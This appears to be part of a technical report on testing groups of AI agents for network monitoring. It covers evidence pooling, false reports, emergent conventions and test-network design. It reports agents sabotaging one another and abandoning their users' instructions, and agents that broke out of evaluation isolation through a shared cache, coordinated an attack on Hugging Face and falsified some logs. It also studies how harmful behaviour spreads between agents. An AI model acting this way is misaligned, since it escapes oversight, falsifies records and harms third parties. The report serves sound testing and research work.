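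In AgentsNet, the better models almost always reached consensus on the same three kinds of sparse network, with 4 to 16 agents and the same rule for the number of rounds. A weaker model or the luck of single runs is therefore a likelier explanation for MAFBench's different result than the sparse networks. Connecting every agent to every other may help a weak model, but the evidence does not show that it is necessary.

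Fully connecting 100 agents also takes 4,950 links, and separate owners will rarely open a direct channel to everyone else's agents. A controller that shows all the agents the same summary could give them a similar view with only 100 links. MAFBench did not test this properly, because it used a fully connected network in place of the central hub.

The two benchmarks also seem to disagree about colouring, with a score near zero for 100 agents in AgentsNet and 0.97 in MAFBench. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap. MAFBench's main text implies partial credit for colouring, although an appendix describes it as pass-or-fail. With partial credit, 0.97 would mean a few clashes remained, which AgentsNet would count as a failure. A few clashes may be tolerable in a restart schedule, but not when two agents both believe they are in charge of the firewall.

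### When each agent holds a different fact

Monitoring agents have to agree on the right answer, even when only one of them knows the deciding fact. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study this problem in people, and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces these tasks to work by Stasser and Titus. Each member of a group sees only some of the facts, and those favour a wrong option even though the full set favours the right one.

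Suppose four agents must decide whether a large upload is a routine backup or data theft. All four know three facts that suggest a backup:

- The upload started at 2 a.m., when backups usually run.
- Its size was normal for a backup.
- It went to the cloud provider that the company uses.

Each agent also knows one fact that suggests theft:

- The file server's agent knows that the backup program was not running.
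- The login server's agent knows that the user signed in from a new country.
- The firewall's agent knows that the receiving account does not belong to the company.
- The payroll server's agent knows that the same user had just copied the salary files.

Each agent sees the same three facts pointing to a backup and a different one pointing to theft, so if all facts carry equal weight, all four agents vote for a backup. Together, however, they hold three facts for a backup and four for theft. As with a port scan spread over many servers, combining verdicts cannot help, so the agents have to exchange the facts themselves.

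Human groups are bad at pooling evidence. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. In the upload example, the equivalent would be four agents telling each other that backups run at 2 a.m., which they all know, instead of reporting what only one of them has seen. Research reviewed in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* also found that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

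The AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. Each model went through 400 episodes. In groups running Claude Mythos 5, a majority voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

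The lower range is close to chance. If four agents vote at random between two options, the right one gets at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. So for most of the models, discussion did little to overcome the misleading facts that all the agents had, even though the same models could easily solve the problem when given all the facts together.

A single-node test usually puts all the evidence in one place. The two agents in the 2025 prototype, for instance, worked from the same recording. Agents with a near-perfect score under those conditions could still have a group score of 85% or 17%, and the single-node result would not show which to expect.

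### When one agent sends false reports

Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which an agent should not believe everything it hears. One agent, the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scouts, which are simple scripts. The reports partly overlap, and one scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

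Overlapping measurements make it possible to identify an agent that reports false data. Suppose three agents measure the delay on the same link, and two report 400 milliseconds while the third reports 20. A single conflict could be a faulty measurement, but an agent that repeatedly contradicts the other two deserves less trust, even about links that only it measures.

Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. As one scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy.

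A tester can run this experiment on a single node because the scouts are scripts and only one real agent is under test. The result is limited, though, because a real attacker could lie rarely, or only about things that no other agent can check. A company that wants its agents to catch false reports therefore has to place them so that at least three can observe anything important.

The two experiments call for opposite responses to a lone report. In the upload example, the only agent that mentions the salary files is right, whereas the lone dissenter among the scouts is lying. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would help with one problem and worsen the other. The agents need to distinguish a report that adds something the others could not see from one that contradicts what they did see. A developer who changes the prompt to improve one score should therefore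 rerun both tests.

### When a group does better than one agent

Splitting work between agents can greatly improve or worsen performance, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four group designs. The latest version, from 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The members of each group shared a token budget equal to that of a single agent. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

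In the independent design, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, a controller assigns parts of the task and checks the results. The agents debate each other in the other two designs, only one of which has a controller. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the first two designs.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
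|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the controller can then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a game in which players craft objects from materials, each step depends on the one before. Controllers still split the work, for example by having one agent look up a recipe, another check the materials and a third do the crafting. A single agent could do all of this in three short steps, so the messages between agents used up the budget unnecessarily.

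Checking 200 servers for the same sign of a break-in is easy to divide among agents, but monitoring also includes work like following one intruder from machine to machine, which is hard to divide because each discovery determines where to look next. The command-line benchmark is the closest to monitoring because it includes system administration and security. But each configuration attempted only 20 of its tasks, so individual scores could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

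Anthropic found a clearer benefit in a search for software flaws. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them choose where to look in 15 open-source projects. The agents, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately on assigned directories found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside those directories. Within them, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, which is a good reason to use both methods. Individual mistakes also did little harm, because an agent that missed a flaw did not disrupt the others' work.

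Larger groups did not always do better. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents on two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating groups running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. With a fixed budget, each extra agent leaves less for the others and adds messages for them to read. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, while centralised groups needed 28 and groups with both a controller and debate needed 44.

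### How far a single agent's score predicts the group's

Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs on the two benchmarks they added last. It also fits the broad pattern, since the largest gain came where single agents were weak and the largest loss where they were strong.

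The exact threshold is less certain because it depends on an estimate of how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's score, and that estimate did not clearly hold up under the study's stricter statistical checks. A simpler result did hold up: groups tend to score higher where single agents score higher. The threshold also has exceptions. On office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, well above the threshold, but debating groups without a controller still did slightly better, at 66.4%.

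The study's full formula also uses the number of tools, the number of agents and measures of how they coordinate. It explains about 40% of the variation in success between configurations it was not fitted to. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of such configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it could not reliably predict success rates for a new kind of task, none of the six benchmarks is about monitoring, and the models are from 2025. A company should therefore use these results to decide what to test rather than as a forecast.

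The first version of the study, from December 2025, reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. The latest version explains that these numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. They cannot be multiples of the failure rate, because single agents already failed on 53% of tasks and even 4.4 times that would exceed 100%. The latest version puts the failure rate at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. Independent agents, for example, failed on 63% of tasks.

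### Comparing one agent with split evidence

A company can test how well its agents share evidence by giving the same facts first to one agent and then to a group. The agents can all run on one machine, because the test examines their messages, not the network that carries them.

1. Collect at least 100 past or invented incidents with known causes, and break the evidence for each into separate facts. In some incidents, the facts that everyone shares should point to the right answer. Otherwise, a group that always sides with the dissenter would get full marks.
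2. Give one agent all the facts. If it gets an incident wrong, the problem is inference, and a group's failure on that incident reveals little about coordination.
3. Give every agent in a group the shared facts, and divide the rest among them. Ask each agent for a verdict before it reads any messages. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) recommends this vote as the baseline, because asking one agent many times can never bring together facts that it does not have.
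4. Let the agents exchange messages, and then ask each one for a separate final verdict. *CollabSim* (2026) likewise requires independent votes before and after discussion.
5. Give a new agent the shared facts and the group's messages, with the verdicts removed, and ask for its own verdict.
6. Run the group again with all the facts given to every agent. If it now does worse than the single agent, the discussion itself is doing harm.

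The fifth step locates the problem. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Condition | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 96% |
| Group majority before any messages | 12% |
| Group majority after discussion | 60% |
| New agent reading the group's messages | 88% |

Discussion helped a lot, but the group is still 36 percentage points behind the single agent. The new agent recovers 28 of those points from the messages alone, so the group usually had the facts it needed and failed to act on them. The other 8 points probably reflect facts that the agents didn't send or didn't state clearly enough. Requiring agents to list their evidence before giving a verdict might help there. Recovering the 28 points requires changing how the agents reach a decision, such as by letting an agent that did not take part in the discussion decide.

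The tester can then vary the number of agents, the topology and the model, one at a time. *BASIS* (2026), for example, tests whether agents do better when told to consider what the others may know, while keeping the facts, the number of agents and the discussion schedule the same.

**Number of agents.** *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) deals out the same clues in turn to groups of 8, 16 or 24 agents. A drop in accuracy as the group grows could therefore come from the group's size or from each agent having fewer clues. The tester can separate these effects by adding agents that know only the shared facts, which enlarges the majority while leaving the private facts with the same agents. The tester should also report results for groups with the same total token budget as the single agent, since four agents with a full budget each can use four times as many tokens.

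A sensible test compares at least a fully connected group, a ring, and a star with a controller. The number of rounds has to suit each topology. In a ring of eight agents, a fact needs four rounds to reach the opposite side, so the agents would fail a three-round test however good they were.

**Model.** Anthropic's results differed so much between models that a supplier's model update is reason enough to repeat the test. Groups that mix models need separate tests. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, centralised mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the stronger model, while mixed groups that debated scored 2 points higher.

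With 100 incidents, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so detecting small differences between topologies will take several hundred incidents. After settling on a design, the tester should have one agent send false facts in some runs. A group that learned to recover hidden evidence by believing every fact that only one agent reports will do badly in those runs.

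## Testing for group behaviour that no agent shows alone

A group of agents can do its assigned task well and still develop habits that nobody asked for. The cleanest comparison so far is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Agents tested alone showed no clear preference between two letters, but groups of the same agents nearly always settled on the same letter.

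### A preference that appears in groups

In the experiment, 24 copies of one language model played a game. In each round, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose Q or M without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds but not the fact that there were more than two players.

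The researchers first collected thousands of opening choices from agents with empty memories. They then ran 40 groups of each model until each group agreed on a letter.

| Model | Lone agents choosing the letter that groups favoured | Groups that settled on it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

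Chance could explain the Claude result, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but it could not explain the Llama results.

The cause was how the agents reacted to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, and then Q when its partner chose M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, this difference had raised the overall share of M to 56%, and each successful match on M then made M more likely in later rounds. Every agent had the bias, but testing one with an empty memory could not reveal it.

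Agreement could also be fragile when the researchers added agents that always played the other letter. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent was enough to overturn agreement on the less favoured letter, while overturning agreement on the favoured letter took six. If monitoring agents settle on a shared habit in the same way, such as labelling unclear uploads as backups, one faulty or compromised agent might be able to change it.

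Group behaviour can also depend on the number of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how models respond to each possible memory and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes. For one pair of words, lone Llama agents preferred the first but groups of six or more favoured the second, so a pilot with four agents would have missed the reversal.

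Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and repeated its outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, reply that every model they asked answered that it had a single opponent, and that different models developed different biases. Recognising the game might explain why groups agree, but it doesn't easily explain why they favour a particular letter. Either way, a tester could not have predicted the group's choice from the opening choices of lone agents.

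### Giving one agent the group's experiences

If the bias comes from how agents react to events, a tester can look for it by showing those events to one agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested a simple decision this way in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. In their simulated social networks, 1,000 agents running the small model Mistral 7B decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They also put the same question to single agents, 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers. Simulations based on the single agents' answers closely matched most of the networks of interacting agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

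The predictions failed when they left out how many contacts an agent had. Agents almost never shared a post that 2 of their 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

A monitoring agent might face a similar decision about whether to raise an alert after its neighbours do. It gets a new chance with each neighbour's report. If f(m) is the probability that it joins in when it learns of the mth report, the probability that it has joined by then is

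F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m)).

With probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% for the first three reports, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 57%. A tester who asked the agent only once, after all three reports, would expect 40%.

This worked because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. An agent with months of history and written messages from its neighbours can face too many situations to measure one by one, so the tester still has to run real groups.

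### When copies choose alike

Some group problems arise without any communication between agents. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, agents running the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name. Monitoring agents that notice the same outage might all move their traffic to the same backup server. If each of five agents independently has a 60% chance of picking that server, at least two will pick it 91% of the time.

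A tester can find this tendency without a group, by running one agent 30 times in the same situation and counting how many different choices it makes. The tendency resembles correlated errors, except that each choice may be reasonable by itself. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run different models. But a company that installs one agent with one prompt on 200 nodes can't rely on that variation.

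Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Monitoring agents could overload a shared log server in the same way, probably during an attack, when all of them need it. At 30 requests a second each, 200 agents would send 6,000 requests a second. A lone agent on an idle server gets an immediate answer and has no reason to repeat its request, so the single-node test should include a server that is already busy.

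Limits on each agent help only if someone adds them up. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give the example of service agents that each compensate a customer within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap. Similarly, a permission layer that allows each agent ten blocks a day would let 200 agents make 2,000 a day.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model shared a server, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

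All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Two owners could create this situation by accident. For example, a hospital might instruct its agent to keep a records server reachable, while a supplier instructs its own agent to cut off any machine that behaves suspiciously. Each agent would detect an unknown program with administrator rights undoing its changes, as it might during an intrusion. Ordinary automation can also get stuck undoing another program's changes, but it does not start concealing its activity from that program.

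The final state alone is a poor basis for scoring such a test. In some Mythos 5 episodes, an agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. On a hospital server, even a short lockout could do harm. In several episodes, the truce involved a contest to see which version ran best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. The tester should therefore record the worst state each run reached and whether each agent kept following its user's instructions.

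### Test runs that were not separate

To find out what a group adds, the tester needs agents that are isolated from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to isolate them this way. But the agents installed software through the same package service, and some noticed traces of others in its cache. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the cache as a message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

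OpenAI reports that agents had already communicated through the package service in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert should also have led them to question whether the runs still counted as separate tests.

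The rule of three assumes independent trials. If 300 agents can read each other's notes, their 300 clean runs may count as far fewer independent trials, and in the worst case as only one. Similarly, 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, but a lone agent would not necessarily attack 58% of the time. The records may also be unreliable. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so testers should keep their logs where the agents cannot change them.

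Anderson describes similar behaviour in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) examines another OpenAI evaluation, in which agents wrote to a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje estimates that about 876 runs took part. The agents adopted common formats for their notes within a day, but Lütje found no clear link between coordination and progress on the tasks.

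Lütje at first concluded that newcomers had learned one format from other agents' pages, but later withdrew that conclusion. Of the newcomers who adopted the format, 40% had first requested pages that contained it, but so had 32% of those who did not adopt it. The wiki's logs did not record whether agents had used the pages they requested. A company that runs its own test can record what each agent reads and what it does next.

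Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for similar openings in 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, they put newly generated code words in one supposedly separate environment and tried to read them from another. All three arrived intact. The attempt failed in another set-up, where each environment had its own network. No AI took part in these checks, so they show that a path existed, but not that an agent would find it.

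### How a rare deviation could spread

Wu and colleagues combine such openings with a model from epidemiology. In the model, an agent occasionally starts doing something forbidden without outside influence. It may pass its plan to other agents, which may adopt it, and correction removes affected agents from circulation.

Even rare deviations soon occur somewhere in a large network. If 200 agents each make 50 independent decisions a day, and one decision in 10,000 starts a deviation, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. What happens next depends on

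R₀ = d × q,

where d is the average number of agents that an affected agent passes the plan to before correction, and q is the share of recipients who adopt it. Suppose an affected agent contacts four others an hour and correction takes half an hour, so that d = 2. If 40% of recipients adopt the plan, R₀ is 0.8 and the average outbreak stops at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. If 60% adopt it, R₀ is 1.2 and the plan can spread through much of the network. Correcting agents twice as fast would bring R₀ down to 0.6. Preventing some of the original deviations would make outbreaks rarer but would not make them smaller.

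To study adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a forbidden action. They gave the agent a normal task, a direct request to do harm, or an instruction to continue work in progress, with a record that ended just before the harmful step. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agent took the harmful step.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Unfinished harmful work |
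|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts harmful behaviour may therefore still continue it. But these percentages are not values of q, because the harmful record came from a modified model and appeared as the agent's own earlier work, whereas a real agent would meet the idea in another agent's message. The results also depended heavily on where the record stopped. DeepSeek did no harm in any scenario when the record stopped at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, although it often timed out or left the task unfinished. Each model attempted each scenario once per condition, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. No agent passed anything on to another, so spread between agents remains a hypothesis.

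### How much the group added

The agents in the OpenAI incident may have been inclined to misbehave before they met. Anderson notes that they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. METR found that these agents usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models ran with reduced safeguards. A monitoring agent with a feasible task and normal safeguards has less reason to look for ways to cheat.

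The group still made a difference. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some gathered information for others at the risk of failing their own tasks. Anderson cites an agent that gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. Prior inclination is probably a better explanation of which agents joined than of how far they went.

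Laboratory experiments avoid this self-selection problem but are more artificial. Choosing between Q and M has no consequences, and few companies would deliberately give three agents contradictory orders. Anderson also mentions Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. The published results are therefore a better guide to which behaviours to test for than to how often they will occur.

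### Comparing agents alone and together

Suppose a company wants to know whether ten agents will block addresses without approval more often as a group.

1. List everything that more than one run can change, including caches, accounts, work folders and outside websites. Write a new random code to each from one run and try to read it from another, both before and after writing. Repeat this with a run that starts later, because some stores keep their contents. Also open one channel on purpose, to confirm that the check can find one.
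2. Give each of the ten agents its own copy of the network, with the tools, tasks, memory and running time it would have in the group. Include a busy server and a task that cannot be completed.
3. Put the same ten agents on one network, but without messages. They may still affect each other, because one agent's blocks change the traffic that the others see. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices through a public list even with no direct way to communicate.
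4. Allow messages, and change nothing else.

Each set of ten agents counts as one run. If a lone agent makes an unapproved block in 1% of runs, ten independent agents will produce at least one in 9.6% of runs (1 − 0.99^10), or about 3 in 30. The results might be:

| Condition | Runs with an unapproved block |
|---|---|
| Ten separate networks | 3 of 30 |
| One network, no messages | 4 of 30 |
| One network, with messages | 12 of 30 |

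Sharing a network made little difference here, but exchanging messages seems to have made a large one. A gap as wide as 4 against 12 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the tester should repeat the last two conditions before redesigning anything. The logs should also support the explanation. Before Ma and colleagues attribute a failure to the interaction between agents, they identify where the agents interacted, how this contributed to the failure, which rule the agents broke, and the log entries that connect these. They also count failures that a later check caught, which a test of the final result would miss.

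Test runs have to be long enough for habits to form. In the OpenAI incident, the attack began about three days after the first message on the board. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents bargained for time on one machine over a series of tasks. Agents that kept their memories between tasks developed lasting rules and alliances, and sometimes favoured an ally over another agent with a similar claim. This happened mainly with newer models. Agents that started with a larger budget won early on but not later. A test that stopped after one task would have missed the alliances and exaggerated the advantage of a larger budget.

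As in the tests of shared evidence, groups that mix models need separate tests. Anthropic's three rival agents always ran the same model as each other, so the 98% truce rate does not show how Mythos 5 would treat an agent running Sonnet 4.6. For a federation with three models, a reasonable start is three groups of ten identical agents and six groups in which nine agents run one model and the tenth runs another. The nine-to-one groups matter because a newly joined organisation may bring only one agent, and in the letter game one stubborn agent among 48 changed what the rest did.

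## Choosing the test network and its size

Tests of how agents share evidence can run on one computer, but delay, load and failure depend on the machines and the links between them. Few testers can borrow 200 machines, so they have to choose which parts of the network to build with real hardware.

| Test network | What is real | What is replaced | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several processes on one machine | The agents' code | Links, separate clocks, separate machines | Response times, or survival when a machine fails |
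| Containers on one machine | The agents' code and its installation | Links, separate clocks, separate kernels | Load on each node, or timing when the host is busy |
| Network simulation | Sometimes the agents' code | Links, traffic, usually the clock | Running costs, or faults that the model leaves out |
| Laboratory testbed | Machines, clocks, short links | Users, attackers, distance | False-alarm rates at the company's own sites |
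| Copy of production | Machines, settings, perhaps recorded traffic | Users' reactions, other owners | The effects of the agents' actions |

The last row includes actions because recorded traffic does not change in response to them. If an agent blocks a laptop, the recording continues as before, whereas a real user would phone the help desk or switch to another network.

### What one host hides and adds

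Agents on one host share a clock. Suppose a controller treats reports as one event if their timestamps are within a second of each other. This works on one host, but if two machines' clocks differ by three seconds, the controller will count one attack as two.

Containers on one machine also share a kernel, as FedMon's three clusters did, and this can distort what a monitoring agent measures. In an ordinary Linux container, the standard system files show the processor load of the whole host, so fifty agents can report the same load and seem to agree.

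Messages between agents on the same host usually arrive in under a millisecond and are rarely lost. If the host crashes, every agent stops at once, so the test does not show how surviving agents would respond to the loss of one machine.

Competition for a shared processor can cause faults that would not occur on separate machines. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) studied Cassandra, a database whose nodes regularly exchange status messages and mark a neighbour as dead when its messages stop. In a real deployment of 256 nodes, a known bug made nodes mark live neighbours as dead about 2,000 times. With all the nodes on one PC, this happened 21,000 times, because nodes also stopped sending messages while they waited for the processor.

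A tester can detect this distortion by timing an event that should occur at regular intervals. Stuardo and colleagues accepted delays of up to 10%. By that standard, a 16-core PC could run only about 50 unmodified Cassandra nodes, although its processor still had spare capacity.

Another remedy is to slow down the clock that the agents see. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) describes DieCast, a tool that can run ten virtual machines on one host and advance their clocks by only a tenth of a second per real second. Each machine then seems to have the host to itself, but the test takes ten times as long. This would mislead a tester whose agents use a language model over the internet, because the model would still run at normal speed and a three-second reply would seem to take 0.3 seconds.

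### NetMoniAI: a controller and eight simulated nodes

NetMoniAI, published in August 2025, comes from the same group as the single-node prototype. In it, an agent on each node assesses that node's traffic and reports to a controller. The controller suggests responses, but the agents make the final decision.

Zambare and colleagues ran the first test on a single Ubuntu machine. They added a 600-millisecond delay and limited the link to 1 megabit per second. The agent detected the delay, recorded 25 seconds of traffic and sent a summary to a language model, which identified 422 normal packets and no attack. That was correct, since the researchers had slowed the link themselves. They report that the whole process took under 5 seconds from the first sign of trouble, which is impossible if that includes the 25-second recording.

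The second test used ns-3, a network simulator. The paper mentions simulations of up to 50 nodes, but the experiment it describes in detail used eight nodes and lasted ten seconds. Node 1 flooded nodes 4 and 6 with 5 megabits per second of traffic while two pairs of nodes exchanged harmless messages. The controller correctly identified node 1 as the attacker and nodes 4 and 6 as the main victims.

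The paper calls this a "coordinated multi-source intrusion", but the attack had one source and two targets. Either the controller produced the label and misclassified the attack, or the researchers chose it and overstated what they had tested.

Beyond the single-node result, the experiment shows only that a controller can turn reports from several agents into one correct account of who attacked whom. It does not show that the controller was necessary, because the agent on node 4 could have identified the flood and its source alone. Every node also recorded all the traffic its network interface could pick up, so some agents may have recorded the entire attack. A better test would spread a scan so thinly over the nodes that no single agent recorded enough of it to justify an alert.

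One detected attack is also only one trial, which by the exact bound rules out only failure rates above 95%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't compare network sizes, so its claim that the design scales has little support.

The timing is also unclear. The recording in the first test lasted longer than this whole simulation, so the agents must have followed a different schedule. If the simulator paused while the language model generated its response, or if the agents worked from saved recordings, the result would not include the model's delay.

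### DEMon: 300 containers on one server

*A Decentralized and Self-Adaptive Approach for Monitoring Volatile Edge Environments* (Ilager, Fahringer and colleagues, 2024) gives much more evidence about size. Its system, DEMon, has no controller. The nodes gossip, meaning each regularly sends the data it holds to a few others chosen at random. DEMon spreads measurements but does not analyse them, so the results concern coordination, not inference.

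Gossip should scale well. If each node sends a fact to three others per round, the number of nodes that have it can at most quadruple each round. Reaching 50 nodes takes at least three rounds (4³ = 64), and reaching 300 takes at least five (4⁵ = 1,024).

Ilager and colleagues ran 50 to 300 containers on a 40-core server, in steps of 50, and repeated each run three times. With three messages per round, all 300 nodes discovered each other in fewer than 25 rounds. This is well above the minimum of five, partly because some messages go to nodes that already have the information. Containers that started early may also have raised the figure, because the researchers used the highest round count of any node. Competition for the processor was probably mild, because each agent used less than 0.75% of a core on average, or a little over two cores for all 300.

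More worryingly, the data that nodes held about each other gradually became older over 30 minutes with 300 nodes. Ilager and colleagues say this is expected, because nodes keep producing new data while older data is still spreading. That explains why the data is always somewhat out of date, but its age should level off if the network is keeping up. A continuing rise would mean that nodes were falling further behind, and a test that stops once the nodes have found each other would miss this.

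The host server's capacity limited the comparison between DEMon and a rival system, FogMon2. In FogMon2, ordinary nodes report to leaders, which share the data with each other. FogMon2 needed fewer messages than DEMon in small networks, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew. Fahringer (2025), in *Decentralized Epistemic-Based Communication Protocols for Volatile Edge Systems*, concludes that DEMon scales better. But the server could hold only 80 FogMon2 nodes, partly because they take more demanding measurements, so the two systems were never compared at 100 nodes or more. FogMon2 was also counted as finished once its leaders had information about every node, whereas DEMon was finished only once all nodes had it.

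Ilager and colleagues also ran DEMon on 12 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, to test whether its data could help users find a suitable machine for image recognition. Measuring the spread of data on both the 12 Pis and 12 containers would have shown how much the single server distorted the results. A company can make the same comparison at whatever network size its laboratory allows.

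### Why three nodes reproduce most failures

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five distributed databases and data-processing systems, and worked out the fewest nodes needed to reproduce each one. One node was enough for 37% of the failures, two for 84% and three for 98%.

The order of events mattered more than the number of nodes. Of the failures, 77% needed at least two events, such as a write followed by a restart, and order was important in 88% of those. A similar failure in monitoring could need only two agents and a controller:

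1. The first agent blocks an address, and the controller saves it on a list for new agents.
2. The administrator unblocks the address, but the controller does not update the list.
3. A second agent joins, receives the old list and blocks the address again.

Each step works by itself, and a test with 200 agents would miss the problem if none of them joined late.

Large networks still have more failures, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to their more varied workloads and faults. Rare sequences of events also have more chances to occur in a large network. Suppose any three agents have a one-in-a-million chance each day of exchanging messages in an order that causes a failure. A test with three agents would take about 2,700 years on average to find the failure. A network of 200 agents contains 1,313,400 groups of three, so it would have the failure about once a day. Three nodes can reproduce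 such a failure, but the tester has to force many different orders of events to find it.

The study covers confirmed software bugs in mature data systems, so it is weaker evidence about language models, which may agree less as the group grows.

### Bugs that need hundreds of nodes

One of the 198 failures occurred only with more than 1,024 nodes. It happened when the number of connections passed an operating-system limit and the software mishandled the resulting error.

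Stuardo and colleagues searched specifically for bugs that appear only at scale and found 55 in seven systems. A later thesis, *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems* (2022), collected over 350 from ten. These counts are compatible with the three-node finding. The five systems that Yuan and colleagues studied had 17,216 reported failures. If the observed share, one in 198, held across all of them, about 87 would need a large network.

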